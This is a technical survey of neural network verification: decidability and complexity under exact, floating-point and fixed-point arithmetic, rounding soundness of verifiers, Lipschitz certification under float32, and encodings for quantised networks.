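A feedforward ReLU network takes an input of fixed size and applies each layer once. An algorithm can verify such a network in any of the three arithmetics, and the choice affects only how much time or memory verification needs. But when a network can run for any number of steps or read inputs of any length, verification can be undecidable in exact arithmetic and decidable once every number has a fixed bit-width. For feedforward networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, nobody knows whether exact verification is decidable.

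### Running a network on its own output

A neural controller that steers a vehicle runs repeatedly, and each decision affects the input to the next one. Bournez and colleagues study a simple version of this, a ReLU network that repeatedly takes its own output as input. It has four inputs and four outputs, all between 0 and 1, and at most four neurons per layer. The question is whether any allowed starting point ever leads to a forbidden region.

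In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has finitely many internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it eventually halts. In the network, one number encodes the tape to the left of the head, a second encodes the machine's state and the rest of the tape, a third is scratch space, and the fourth records errors.

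The construction stores a tape as a single number, written in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3. A cell containing 0 becomes the digit 1, and a cell containing 1 becomes the digit 3. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which equals 55/64. Each cell takes two bits because a base-4 digit takes two binary digits.

Ordinary binary digits would cost only one bit per cell, but they don't work. The tapes 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 0, 0, 0, … would both be the number 1/2. The first binary digit also jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, whereas the output of a ReLU network never jumps. In the base-4 code, a number that starts with 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The network can use the gap between them to change its output gradually. It reads the first digit with

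lead(x) = 1 + 8·relu(x − 1/2) − 8·relu(x − 3/4).

For x = 55/64, this gives 1 + 23/8 − 7/8 = 3. The network deletes the first digit by computing 4x − lead(x), which gives 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4. It adds a digit d at the front by computing (x + d)/4. To move the head one cell to the right, it deletes a digit from the right-hand part of the tape and adds a digit to the left-hand part.

The input region causes the same difficulty as in the translation from 3SAT, where 1/2 could be mistaken for a truth value. A box of allowed inputs contains many numbers that encode no tape, such as 1/8, which is 0.02 in base 4. The network cannot convert them into valid codes, because every continuous function from a box into the set of valid codes is constant. Before each step, it therefore checks the digits the machine is about to read and raises the fourth number if one is invalid. For 1/8, the fourth number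 rises to 1/2. The fourth number can never fall, and the forbidden region requires it to be 0, so an invalid input cannot produce a false "yes".

The difficulty of the query depends on how it limits the number of steps. If the limit is written in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols, stacking that many copies of the network gives an ordinary feedforward network, and the problem is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, 20 digits allow a million steps, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, even when the allowed region is a single point and there is no input to search for.

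### Why a fixed bit-width ends this

The imitation needs numbers with unlimited digits. Each deletion multiplies the number by 4, along with any error in it, so after k deletions an initial error has grown by a factor of 4^k. A float32 number has 24 significant bits, counting the leading 1, so it can hold about 12 tape cells. The usual 64-bit format has 53 significant bits and can hold about 26. Once the network has deleted those cells, the remaining digits come from rounding and not from the tape.

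If each number has b bits, the four numbers have at most 2^(4b) combinations of values. Each combination determines the next one, so the sequence must start to repeat within 2^(4b) steps. An algorithm can therefore run the network for that many steps from every allowed starting point, and if the network has not reached the forbidden region by then, it never will. There are about 4.3 billion combinations with 8-bit numbers, which a program could check one by one, and about 3.4 × 10^38 with 32-bit numbers.

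The algorithm needs little memory, because it stores only the current combination and a step counter. Verification of repeated networks is therefore in PSPACE when the bit-width is written out in the query. If layers may have any number of neurons, the problem is also PSPACE-hard, even with a few bits per number. This is because a network can simulate a computer's memory, using a separate neuron to store each cell as 0 or 1 and gates such as relu(x + y − 1) to compute the next contents. Changing from exact arithmetic to a finite format thus turns an undecidable problem into a PSPACE-complete one.

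The undecidability proof also relies on a network that magnifies small differences. Bournez and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that verification is easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, because such a network cannot bring later digits to the front.

### Models that read inputs of any length

Language models process sequences of symbols, which can be arbitrarily long. The basic question about such a model is whether it accepts at least one sequence. This is a verification query that places no condition on the input and requires the output to be 1.

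A state space model reads its input one symbol at a time. Each layer stores a vector h and updates it as h_t = G·h_(t−1) + v_t, where v_t, and sometimes the matrix G, depends on the layer's current input. A small ReLU network then turns h_t into the layer's output. Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* that satisfiability is undecidable for these models in exact arithmetic.

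The proof starts from Minsky machines, simple programs with two counters. A program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is 0. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. The input to the model is a supposed record of a run, listing the program's states and actions. One layer adds up the changes to each counter. Another recovers the previous state, so that the model can check every transition, and a third counts the errors. The model accepts a sequence exactly when it is a correct record of a run that halts.

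Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, compare positions in the input directly. For each position, they compute an average over the others, weighted by how well each matches it. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders, which read a sequence and classify it. Their undecidability proof uses a tiling problem. The input lists square tiles in rows of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, and rules state which tiles may be adjacent. No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether a correct tiling with a given first and last tile exists.

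The encoder has to find each tile's neighbours in the list. For the tile at position k, in row r, the neighbour in the same row is at position k + 1 and the neighbour in the following row is at position k + r. For example, the second row contains positions 2 and 3 and the third row contains positions 4, 5 and 6, so tile 3 is next to tile 5. To find these neighbours, the encoder needs each position's number i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. It also uses "hardmax" attention, which gives all the weight to the best-matching positions. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for softmax, the smoother rule that practical transformers use.

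### Precision that grows with the input

The question remains undecidable under "log precision", which both papers also consider. Numbers are then rounded, but the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A Minsky machine's counter is at most n after n actions, so a record of a million actions needs only about 20 bits per counter, plus a sign. The position sums in the tiling proof grow roughly like n², so they need about twice as many bits. The model can therefore carry out both constructions without a harmful rounding error.

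Whether any algorithm can verify a state space model depends on whether the model must use the same bit-width for inputs of every length. A model with L layers, each storing d numbers of b bits, has at most 2^(Ldb) combinations of stored values. If the same combination occurs at two points before the end of the input, removing the symbols read between those points doesn't change what the model does afterwards. So if the model accepts at least one sequence, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in Ldb.

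An algorithm can guess this sequence symbol by symbol, storing only the current vectors and a counter. This takes polynomial memory if the bit-width is written in unary. If it is written in binary, Alsmann and Lange give only an exponential-memory bound, because a single stored number can then be exponentially long.

A similar cutting argument works for transformer encoders, but the algorithm must keep the symbols it has read, because later positions may refer back to them. The algorithm of Sälzer and colleagues therefore guesses the whole sequence. Their upper bound assumes that the position information repeats after a certain number of positions. Without that assumption, the question is still decidable, because a fixed bit-width limits how many positions the encoder can distinguish, but they give no matching upper bound.

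| Model with a written-out bit-width | Complexity |
|---|---|
| State space model whose matrix G is diagonal and may depend on the input | PSPACE-complete |
| State space model with the same matrix G at every step | NP-hard and in PSPACE |
| Transformer encoder with repeating position information | in NEXPTIME |
| Transformer encoder with any position information | decidable and NEXPTIME-hard |

The hardness in the first row already appears with six bits. It comes from formulas about sequences, such as "A holds until B holds". To check such a formula, the model has to multiply a stored value by a value from the current input, which it cannot do directly if G never changes.

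Limiting the input length, as is common for practical language models, also makes the question decidable. This works even without a fixed bit-width, provided that the model can be evaluated in polynomial time. If the length limit is written in unary, the problem is NP-complete for both kinds of model. The undecidability results thus apply to claims about inputs of every possible length, such as "this classifier never accepts a message that contains a banned word".

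### Graphs of any size

For quantised graph neural networks, verifying the output at a chosen node is PSPACE-complete. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is already this hard with three-bit numbers. The whole numbers from −2 to 3 are enough to make it this hard if sums that are too large saturate. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 are enough if each node has at most two neighbours.

Their algorithm guesses a graph while exploring it. It guesses the values at the chosen node and the contributions its neighbours must make, then checks the neighbours one at a time and discards each finished branch. After m layers, a node's output depends only on nodes at most m steps away, so no branch is longer than that. The algorithm therefore needs only polynomial memory, even when the whole graph is exponentially large.

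In exact arithmetic, whether a verification algorithm exists depends on the activation function and on what the network classifies. Sälzer and colleagues report that earlier work placed verification in PSPACE for activation functions that become constant for large enough inputs, such as a ReLU capped at 1. They describe the known results for the ordinary ReLU as limited. Sälzer and Lange (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that verification is undecidable for networks that classify whole graphs of any size. The two results are not directly comparable because the PSPACE result concerns the output at a single node.

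### Smooth activation functions

Smooth activation functions raise the question of decidability even for an ordinary feedforward network. With ReLU, fixing which neurons are active reduces the query to a linear program. If neurons can compute a polynomial such as x², the query becomes a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. The solutions may be irrational, but an algorithm can still decide whether one exists. Bournez and colleagues cite results by Wurm that verification with a non-linear polynomial activation is exactly as hard as this decision problem, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

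The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), can produce exponentials as well. Take a network with inputs u, z and c, and require that

- σ(c) = 2/3
- σ(z) = σ(u + c)/2.

The first condition makes c equal to ln 2. The right-hand side of the second is then 1/(2 + e^(−u)), so e^(−z) = 1 + e^(−u) and therefore σ(u) = e^z. For example, u = 0 gives σ(u) = 1/2 and z = ln(1/2) ≈ −0.693. Two linear conditions on four sigmoid neurons thus force an output to be the exponential of a negative input.

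Exponentials also let a query express multiplication, because e^s · e^t = e^(s+t). A query can therefore contain equations that combine addition, multiplication and exponentials, at least for numbers between 0 and 1. The same applies to tanh, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1.

Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether one also exists for statements that include the exponential function, and this remains open. Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that the decidability of exact verification with smooth activations such as the sigmoid is equivalent to Tarski's problem. Macintyre and Wilkie (1996), in *On the Decidability of the Real Exponential Field*, showed that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture,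 an unproved conjecture in number theory, is true.

The difficulty is testing exact equality. If an output misses a boundary by 10^(−50), a computer can detect this by calculating enough digits. But if the output lies exactly on the boundary, computing finitely many digits can't prove that the rest will also agree.

A finite format removes this problem because there are finitely many inputs, and an algorithm can run the network on each of them. The algorithm also has to round each value of the sigmoid correctly, which it can always do by computing enough digits. This would fail only if σ(x) lay exactly halfway between two representable numbers. Then σ(x) would be rational, and so would e^(−x), which is impossible when x is a rational number other than 0. Real devices use a fixed routine to approximate the sigmoid, and a verifier can run that routine instead.

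### Allowing a tolerance

Allowing a tolerance also avoids the equality problem, without requiring a finite format. Bournez and colleagues define such a query with a positive number δ. The answer must be "yes" if some allowed input gives an output within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. Otherwise either answer is acceptable, so the verifier never has to decide whether an output lies exactly on a boundary.

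They state that this problem is NP-complete for networks with layers of at most six neurons, provided that the activation function meets three conditions:

- It is continuous and not a polynomial.
- Its slope is continuous around some point and is not zero there.
- A computer can calculate its values, and a limit on its slope over any bounded interval, in polynomial time.

They say that functions including the sigmoid, tanh, GELU and softplus meet these conditions. Both parts of the proof need some repair.

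The witness for membership in NP is again an offending input, and a tolerance allows us to round it to a reasonable length. Suppose each layer multiplies errors by at most 100. Ten layers multiply them by at most 10^20, so an input with 23 correct decimal digits leaves an output error of at most 0.001, which is within a tolerance of δ = 0.01. The rounded input can stay inside the allowed region because the region's corners have short coordinates. The computer then evaluates the network to a similar precision.

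The printed proof instead replaces the smooth network with a ReLU network, but the lemma it cites only shows how to replace a ReLU network with a smooth one. The rounding argument avoids that step, though it requires a bound on the activation function's slope over the whole number line. Every function on the paper's list has such a bound, but the three conditions don't guarantee one. The function relu(x)² meets all three conditions, yet repeated squaring can produce numbers with exponentially many digits, and neither proof then works.

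The proof of NP-hardness needs a clear gap between the network's outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. In Sälzer and Lange's network with one hidden layer, the output y can reach n/2 if a formula with n variables is satisfiable, and is at most n/2 − 1 if it is not. Another neuron that computes relu(y − n/2 + 1) can therefore reach 1 if the formula is satisfiable and always outputs 0 if it is not.

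Smooth neurons can approximate this network closely enough to keep the two cases distinguishable. For example, the softplus expression ln(1 + e^(kx))/k differs from relu(x) by at most 0.7/k, and a sum of many steep sigmoids can approximate a ReLU over a bounded range. So verification with a tolerance of 1/4 is NP-hard for these activations when layers may have any number of neurons.

The limit of six neurons depends on a similar gap in the four-neuron network that simulates a Turing machine. Bournez and colleagues assert that this gap exists but do not prove it. The number that records errors does not provide the gap directly, because a digit that is only just invalid raises that number by an amount within the tolerance.

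Extra layers can create the gap by magnifying the distance between the outputs and the forbidden region. If the exact answer is "no", the smallest such distance is the solution of a linear program with short coefficients, so it is at least 1/2^p for some p polynomial in the length of the query. The network can double this distance p times and cap it at 1 with at most four neurons per layer. The smooth version then has to approximate each ReLU to within an exponentially small error using two extra neurons. Bournez and colleagues state that their method achieves this, and if it does, the six-neuron result holds.

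They prove the same result for networks that take their own output as input, if the step limit in the query is written in unary. A limit written in binary allows exponentially many steps, and errors can grow at each one. Keeping the errors small could require exponentially many digits, and the complexity of that case is open.

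## Does a proof about real numbers hold for the deployed network?

The complexity results so far apply to whichever arithmetic a query specifies. In practice, the device that runs the network determines the arithmetic, so a verifier can't pick the most convenient one. For a ReLU network, real arithmetic would be the most convenient, because verifying the network reduces to linear programming once the activation pattern is known. But a proof over the real numbers may not apply to the device, as the earlier example with the weight 1/3 showed.

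Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can cause errors both when the network runs and when the verifier calculates its proof.

The standard remedy for a verifier's own rounding errors is to represent each real number by an interval between two floating-point numbers, rounding every lower end down and every upper end up so that the interval always contains the true value. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot apply this remedy in a new solver called JET. They report that the verifier PyRAT also rounds this way on ordinary processors, but its version for graphics processors (GPUs) relies on the PyTorch library, which offers no control over the rounding direction. Other tools call mixed-integer programming solvers, which may lose soundness through rounding.

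Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that rounding in a network can invalidate robustness proofs from verifiers that treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors in the optimisation solver inside a verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that break the guarantees of every verifier they tested.

### Two kinds of soundness

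Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. They define the deployed network by its weights and its environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software optimisations and order of operations.

Some environments change the order of operations from one run to the next, so the deployed network can give different outputs for the same input. A practically sound proof has to cover every output with a non-zero probability, but only for inputs that the number format can represent.

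Practical soundness doesn't imply theoretical soundness either. For example, the correct class may score slightly below a rival in exact arithmetic, but rounding may turn this into a tie, which satisfies the robustness condition of Szász and colleagues.

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic removes the verifier's rounding errors, but the resulting proof is still about the network computed over real numbers, not the deployed network.

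### The order of additions

In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, no number lies between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2. If results round towards minus infinity, 2^53 + 1 therefore becomes 2^53, and

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0

when the computer works from left to right. Reordering the terms as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1, which is the exact answer. Rounding to the nearest number, the usual mode, gives the same two results.

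Precision has a similar effect. Evaluated from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision (float32) and 1 in double precision.

A neuron with many inputs adds many products, and there are more than 34 million ways to add even ten numbers two at a time. According to Szász and colleagues, the order depends on factors including the hardware, the memory size, the software libraries and the number of inputs processed together. A GPU may also split a sum between processors that finish at different times.

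Fixed-point arithmetic is less sensitive to the order of additions. Adding two multiples of 1/16 gives another multiple of 1/16, so additions never round, and the order matters only if a partial sum overflows. For example, with whole numbers from −8 to 7 and saturation, calculating 7 + 5 − 5 from left to right gives 2, because 7 + 5 saturates to 7, but calculating 5 − 5 first gives 7. With wrap-around, every order gives the same result. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks as a promising route to practical soundness because their rounding error is bounded.

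### What interval analysis guarantees

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest verification methods. It starts with an interval for each input and calculates an interval for each neuron, layer by layer, rounding outwards. Szász and colleagues prove what it guarantees for plain sums of known numbers. Since every network calculates sums, the failures they find also apply to networks.

The interval contains the exact sum whatever order the verifier adds the terms in. It also contains the computed sum if the device uses the same order, number format and rounding mode. The second claim follows from checking each addition in turn. If two intervals contain the device's values, then adding their lower ends and rounding down gives at most the device's result, and adding their upper ends and rounding up gives at least that result.

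If the device may use a different order, the guarantee fails. The counterexample adds 1, 1 and 2^53 in double precision, with rounding to nearest on the device:

| Order | Interval from the verifier | Sum on the device |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | only 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 |
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 | 2^53 |

A verifier that adds in the first order proves that the sum is greater than 2^53. This is true of the exact sum, but false on a device that adds in the second order.

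One way to cover every summation order is to find the orders that give the smallest and largest sums on the device. The lower end of the interval for the smallest sum is a valid lower bound for all orders, and the upper end of the interval for the largest sum is a valid upper bound.

More precise methods have the same weakness. DeepPoly and CROWN track linear bounds on each neuron instead of plain intervals, but for a sum of known numbers they reduce to interval analysis. DeepZ and RefineZono widen the interval at each addition to allow for rounding. Near 2^53 they widen it by only a few units, which covers the rounding in that addition but not the rounding that occurs when the numbers are added in a different order. If the verifier adds nine 1s first and 2^53 last, its lower bound stays above 2^53. A device that starts with 2^53 and adds the 1s one at a time rounds each of them away and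 returns 2^53, which is below that bound.

### Does practical soundness cost more?

Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to achieve when the order of the additions is unknown. Interval analysis would need the order that gives the smallest sum, and they show that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce it. They suspect that finding this order is NP-hard, citing a similar problem studied by Kao and Wang (2000). Finding the order with the smallest worst-case error is NP-hard when the list contains both positive and negative numbers. Szász and colleagues don't reduce that problem to their own, so their claim remains a hypothesis.

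Under rounding to nearest, their sorting example is also weaker than it looks. It adds 2^53 and three copies of 1.25. The sorted order, which adds the largest number first, gives 2^53 + 6, while adding it last gives 2^53 + 4, so the sorted order doesn't give the smallest sum. But the interval for the sorted order runs from 2^53 to 2^53 + 6, which includes both results. Interval analysis does fail for the numbers 2^53 − 1, 3, 2 and 2. Every addition in sorted order is exact, so the interval contains only 2^53 + 6, but a device that adds the 3 last gets 2^53 + 4.

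Even if the hypothesis is true, practical soundness need not be expensive, because a sound verifier doesn't need the smallest sum. It needs a number that is certainly no larger, and standard error analysis provides one for all orders at once. If a computer adds n numbers and rounds to nearest, without overflow, the result differs from the exact sum by at most

((1 + u)^(n−1) − 1) · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

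where u is 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−53 in double precision. For 1, 1 and 2^53 in double precision, this is just over 2. The computed sum therefore lies between a number just below 2^53 and one just above 2^53 + 4, whatever the order. The calculation needs only one pass through the list.

However, such a bound can be too wide to prove a true property. Szász and colleagues set approximation algorithms aside because a verifier must not make mistakes. That is a good reason to reject an estimate that might be too high, but a lower bound that is too low can only cause a false alarm.

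An unknown order of additions also leaves the complexity class of verification unchanged if the query includes the full number format. The witness then consists of the offending input and the order of additions in each neuron. A computer can check it by running the network in that order, if it can also quickly check whether the device allows that order, so the problem is still in NP. It is also still NP-hard, because the sums in the translation from 3SAT give the same truth values in any order.

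Not knowing the order of operations could make some special cases harder to verify. If the order is known, checking one input takes a single run of the network. But if the hypothesis of Szász and colleagues is right, deciding whether any order gives a forbidden output for that input is NP-hard.

### Leaving a margin for rounding

The simplest repair is to prove a stronger property of the exact network. Suppose the deployed output must stay above 0, and rounding can change the output by at most 0.0033 for any allowed input. If the exact output always stays above 0.0033, the deployed output stays above 0. An existing verifier for exact arithmetic can prove the stronger property with "y is at most 0.0033" as the forbidden output instead of "y is at most 0".

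The figure of 0.0033 comes from a small network with 100 inputs between 0 and 1, ten hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The weights are at most 1/2 in size in the first layer and at most 1 in the second, there are no biases, and the format represents every weight exactly. In float32, the rounding error has two parts:

- **Hidden layer:** The products entering a neuron have a total size of at most 50. For sums of n products, Murray uses the factor (1 + u)^n − 1, because each product rounds as well. With n = 100 this is about 0.000006, so each hidden neuron is wrong by at most 0.0003. ReLU doesn't increase the error.
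- **Output:** The ten hidden errors can add up to 0.003. The output neuron also rounds its own sum, whose ten terms have a total size of about 500, and this adds at most another 0.0003.

The same calculation gives very different results in other formats:

| Format | Largest error in a hidden neuron | Largest error in the output | Is a margin of 0.01 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 2.5 | 28 | no |
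| float32 | 0.0003 | 0.0033 | yes |
| float64 | 6 × 10^−13 | 6 × 10^−12 | yes |

These bounds hold for any order of additions. They assume that the hardware rounds the result of each operation to the nearest representable number and that nothing overflows. Overflow is easy to rule out here because no value comes close to the limit of any of the three formats. Multiplications with extremely small results add a further error, but it is negligible in this example.

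If the exact output can fall below 0.0033, the method can't show whether the deployed network is safe. The verifier can then only try the suspicious inputs on the device or use a method that reproduces the device's rounding. A margin can never settle a query like the 1/3 example, where the exact output lies on the boundary.

### Lipschitz certificates with a rounding bound

Murray uses this idea to build a fast robustness test. The network's margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. The test starts from a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L · d. In exact arithmetic, an input is robust to changes of size ε if its margin over every rival exceeds L · ε.

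The deployed network has no such constant, because rounding can make the output jump even if two inputs are extremely close together. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds two error bounds. One covers the rounding error at the original input, and the other covers the worst rounding error at any input within distance ε. The test requires

computed margin − L · ε − (error at the input) − (worst error nearby) > 0.

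Suppose the computed margin is 0.5, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3. The exact test passes because 0.5 is greater than Lε, which is 0.36. Subtracting error bounds of 0.02 and 0.03 from the difference of 0.14 leaves 0.09, so the input is still certified. With bounds of 0.1 each, the result is −0.06 and the certifier rejects the input.

The certifier bounds the error layer by layer, as in the small example. It multiplies the previous layer's error bound by roughly the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector, then adds the layer's own rounding error. Before each step it checks that the layer can't overflow, because the error formula doesn't apply if it does.

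Murray tested the method on the complete test sets of six float32 networks. An optional version also runs each network in float64 to measure part of the error instead of assuming the worst. The table gives the share of inputs that each test certified as robust:

| Network | Exact test | With rounding bounds | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
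| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the size of the inputs compared with ε. Rounding errors grow with the numbers in the network, while the exact test only has to allow for a change of size ε. The ratio of input size to ε is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the 62-class EMNIST network. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses only about one percentage point.

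In float64, the test certifies exactly the same inputs as in exact arithmetic, but in float16 it certifies none. The test takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a calculation for each image network that takes up to about a minute and a half. This is further evidence that a verifier can be practically sound without being slow, although it can end up certifying fewer inputs.

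Murray also compared the method with ERAN, a toolkit that includes DeepPoly and DeepZ, on the five image networks. ERAN's float32 analysis certified almost nothing on four of them. With a more lenient treatment of rounding, ERAN still kept only 1% to 70% of its exact-arithmetic results on four networks, while Murray's method with float64 measurements kept 77% to 99.9% across all five. These percentages count only images that the network also classifies correctly. Murray calls ERAN sound for floating-point execution, but the results of Szász and colleagues show that it can't be sound when the order of additions is unknown.

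Rounding seems to pose little danger for ordinarily trained networks. Murray searched three float32 image classifiers for false certificates from an earlier certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. At the standard values of ε, a search among images with ordinary 8-bit pixels found none. Other searches found some only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. But the searches were not exhaustive, and the earlier certifier can't detect when a network has unusually large rounding errors. Murray's new test rejected every false certificate found in the study.

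The guarantee assumes that the hardware follows the IEEE 754 standard, rounds every operation to nearest and keeps extremely small results instead of replacing them with zero. Murray gives modified error bounds for hardware that replaces them with zero. The theory doesn't yet cover special low-precision accelerators or fused operations, which combine several steps and round less often.

A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has confirmed the main theory. The checked version assumes the additions are done in sequence, so extending it to other orders relies on a textbook theorem. The certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

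### Writing the arithmetic into the query

An error bound is useful only if the verifier analyzes the network in the arithmetic its user has in mind. VNN-LIB 2.0, the query language that makes users declare number types, also enforces them. Under Roy and colleagues' rules, a query can't compare a float32 value with a float16 value, even though every float16 number is also a float32 number. A constant must also suit its type, so 0.5 would normally be valid as a float32 but not as an int32.

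Real-valued queries form a separate category in which every input and output must have the type "real". Existing tools that ignore rounding can answer these queries without presenting their results as proofs about floating-point networks.

The strict types make it awkward to compare a network with its quantised version. A query can declare that two networks have the same structure and different number types, but it can't directly compare a float32 output of one with an int8 output of the other.

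Declaring float32 still doesn't determine every rounding step. VNN-LIB leaves the meaning of a network to a separate definition, which Roy and colleagues call a network theory. This definition has to assign one mathematical function to each network file, so it has to specify the order of additions if the order affects the result. Most files use the ONNX format, which has no such formal definition yet. In 2024, a working group began writing one for part of ONNX, but it hasn't announced a release date.

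Under VNN-LIB 2.0, a query therefore has a precise meaning once someone supplies such a definition. The standard does not ensure that a particular processor follows the definition, and a device that changes the order of its additions between runs does not compute one fixed function.

### Machine-checked arithmetic

TorchLean provides definitions of this kind inside Lean, a proof assistant. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, describe a network once, as a graph of operations, and then interpret the same graph in several arithmetics:

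- real numbers, for mathematical proofs
- real numbers with rounding after each operation, for proofs about rounding errors
- a bit-by-bit model of float32, including infinities and the special values that represent invalid results
- intervals, for verification.

For the basic operations, George and colleagues prove that the bit-by-bit model agrees with the rounded real numbers as long as no value overflows or becomes invalid. This connects a theorem about rounding errors to a program that manipulates float32 bits. However, the model is slow. One step in the verification of a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

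The proof does not cover the hardware. Users cannot prove properties of Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the processor handles directly, and TorchLean treats GPU programs as external code. A user who wants a guarantee for the device has to assume that the device matches the formal model. For a GPU, George and colleagues list the conditions for a match, including the number format, the rounding mode and the order of additions. Where they have tested agreement but not proved it, they record it as an assumption.

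This also affects their benchmark results. Of 30 queries about digit classifiers, Lean's checker confirmed six as safe, using bounds it calculated with the fast floating-point numbers, so those six results depend on the processor's arithmetic as well as on the theorems. An external program found bounds that would prove 13 queries safe, but George and colleagues count such a result as proved only after Lean has checked it.

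## How does precision affect the running time of verifiers?

A verifier for exact arithmetic can prove properties of many float32 networks if it allows a margin for rounding, but in Murray's tests this approach certified nothing in float16. For coarser formats, such as 6- or 8-bit fixed-point, a verifier generally has to be bit-exact, meaning that it reproduces each rounding step. In the experiments below, bit-exact verifiers take longer with more bits, but the way the tool encodes the query can affect the running time even more.

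### Why linear programming copes badly with rounding

In exact arithmetic, a verifier can fix which ReLU neurons are on and solve the rest as a linear program. The output of a quantised neuron is a step function, which a linear program cannot represent exactly. For example, a neuron that divides a whole number x by 4 and rounds down has an output with 16 steps for x from 0 to 63. A linear program can only require that output to lie between x/4 − 3/4 and x/4.

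Suppose two neurons both compute this function of the same x, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the linear program treats the two bands separately and allows any value from −3/4 to 3/4, so it can't prove that the result stays below 1/2. Without the rounding, it could prove this immediately. The verifier can split the range of x into its 16 steps and check each one, but ten such inputs have 16^10 combinations, about a trillion.

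Each added bit doubles the number of steps and halves their height. Splitting therefore takes more computation as precision increases, while the bands fit more closely. This helps explain why a margin works for float32 but not for a 6-bit network.

### Four ways to encode a rounding step

In an 8-bit network with four fractional bits, multiplying two numbers gives eight fractional bits, so a neuron has to drop four of them. If s is the weighted sum written as a whole number, the neuron computes s/16, rounded down. For s = 75, the result is 4.

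A bit-vector formula represents each number as a string of binary digits, so rounding is a shift. The number 75 is 01001011, and shifting it four places to the right gives 00000100, which is 4. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can expand the whole formula into a Boolean circuit. The strings for a neuron's intermediate results must be long enough to avoid overflow. A product of two 8-bit numbers can take 16 bits, and adding 784 such products takes another 10 bits.

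Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) introduced this encoding for networks with several bits per number in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* They define the network as rounding towards zero, but their formula uses a shift, which rounds down. The results differ for negative sums. For example, s = −75 becomes −4 when rounded towards zero and −5 when shifted. If the neuron then adds a bias of 5, it outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the formula matches a device's output bit for bit only if the device also shifts.

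A second option is a solver with built-in fixed-point numbers, so the formula only has to name the format and the operation. Henzinger and colleagues report that Baranowski and colleagues developed a theory of fixed-point arithmetic for such solvers in 2020 and found it a natural way to describe quantised networks. Baranowski and colleagues built only prototype solvers for it, which limited the size of the networks they could verify.

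An integer program is a set of linear inequalities over whole numbers. It can express the rounding with a whole-number variable q and the condition 16q ≤ s ≤ 16q + 15, which for s = 75 leaves only q = 4. The number of variables doesn't depend on the bit-width, unlike the size of a Boolean circuit. If the solver temporarily lets q be a fraction, it gets the band described above and can then split the range of q only where necessary. *QVIP* (2022) presents an integer-programming verifier for quantised networks.

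The fourth approach treats the network as an ordinary computer program. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) start from C code and replace each addition and multiplication with a function that performs it in fixed-point arithmetic, including the rounding. The user writes the input condition as an "assume" statement and the required output as an "assert" statement. The software verifier ESBMC then translates the code into a formula for an SMT solver. This code rounds every product separately, whereas the formula of Giacobbe and colleagues rounds each neuron's sum once, so the two can describe different functions.

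In one of the paper's examples, whether the property holds also depends on how the inputs are rounded. The network computes relu(2x₁ − 3x₂) + relu(x₁ + 4x₂), and its output must be at least 2.7 for the input (0.749, 0.498). In exact arithmetic the output is 2.745. With six fractional bits and inputs rounded down, it is 2.6875 (the paper prints 2.6867), so the property fails. With inputs rounded to the nearest representable number, the output is 2.75 and the property holds.

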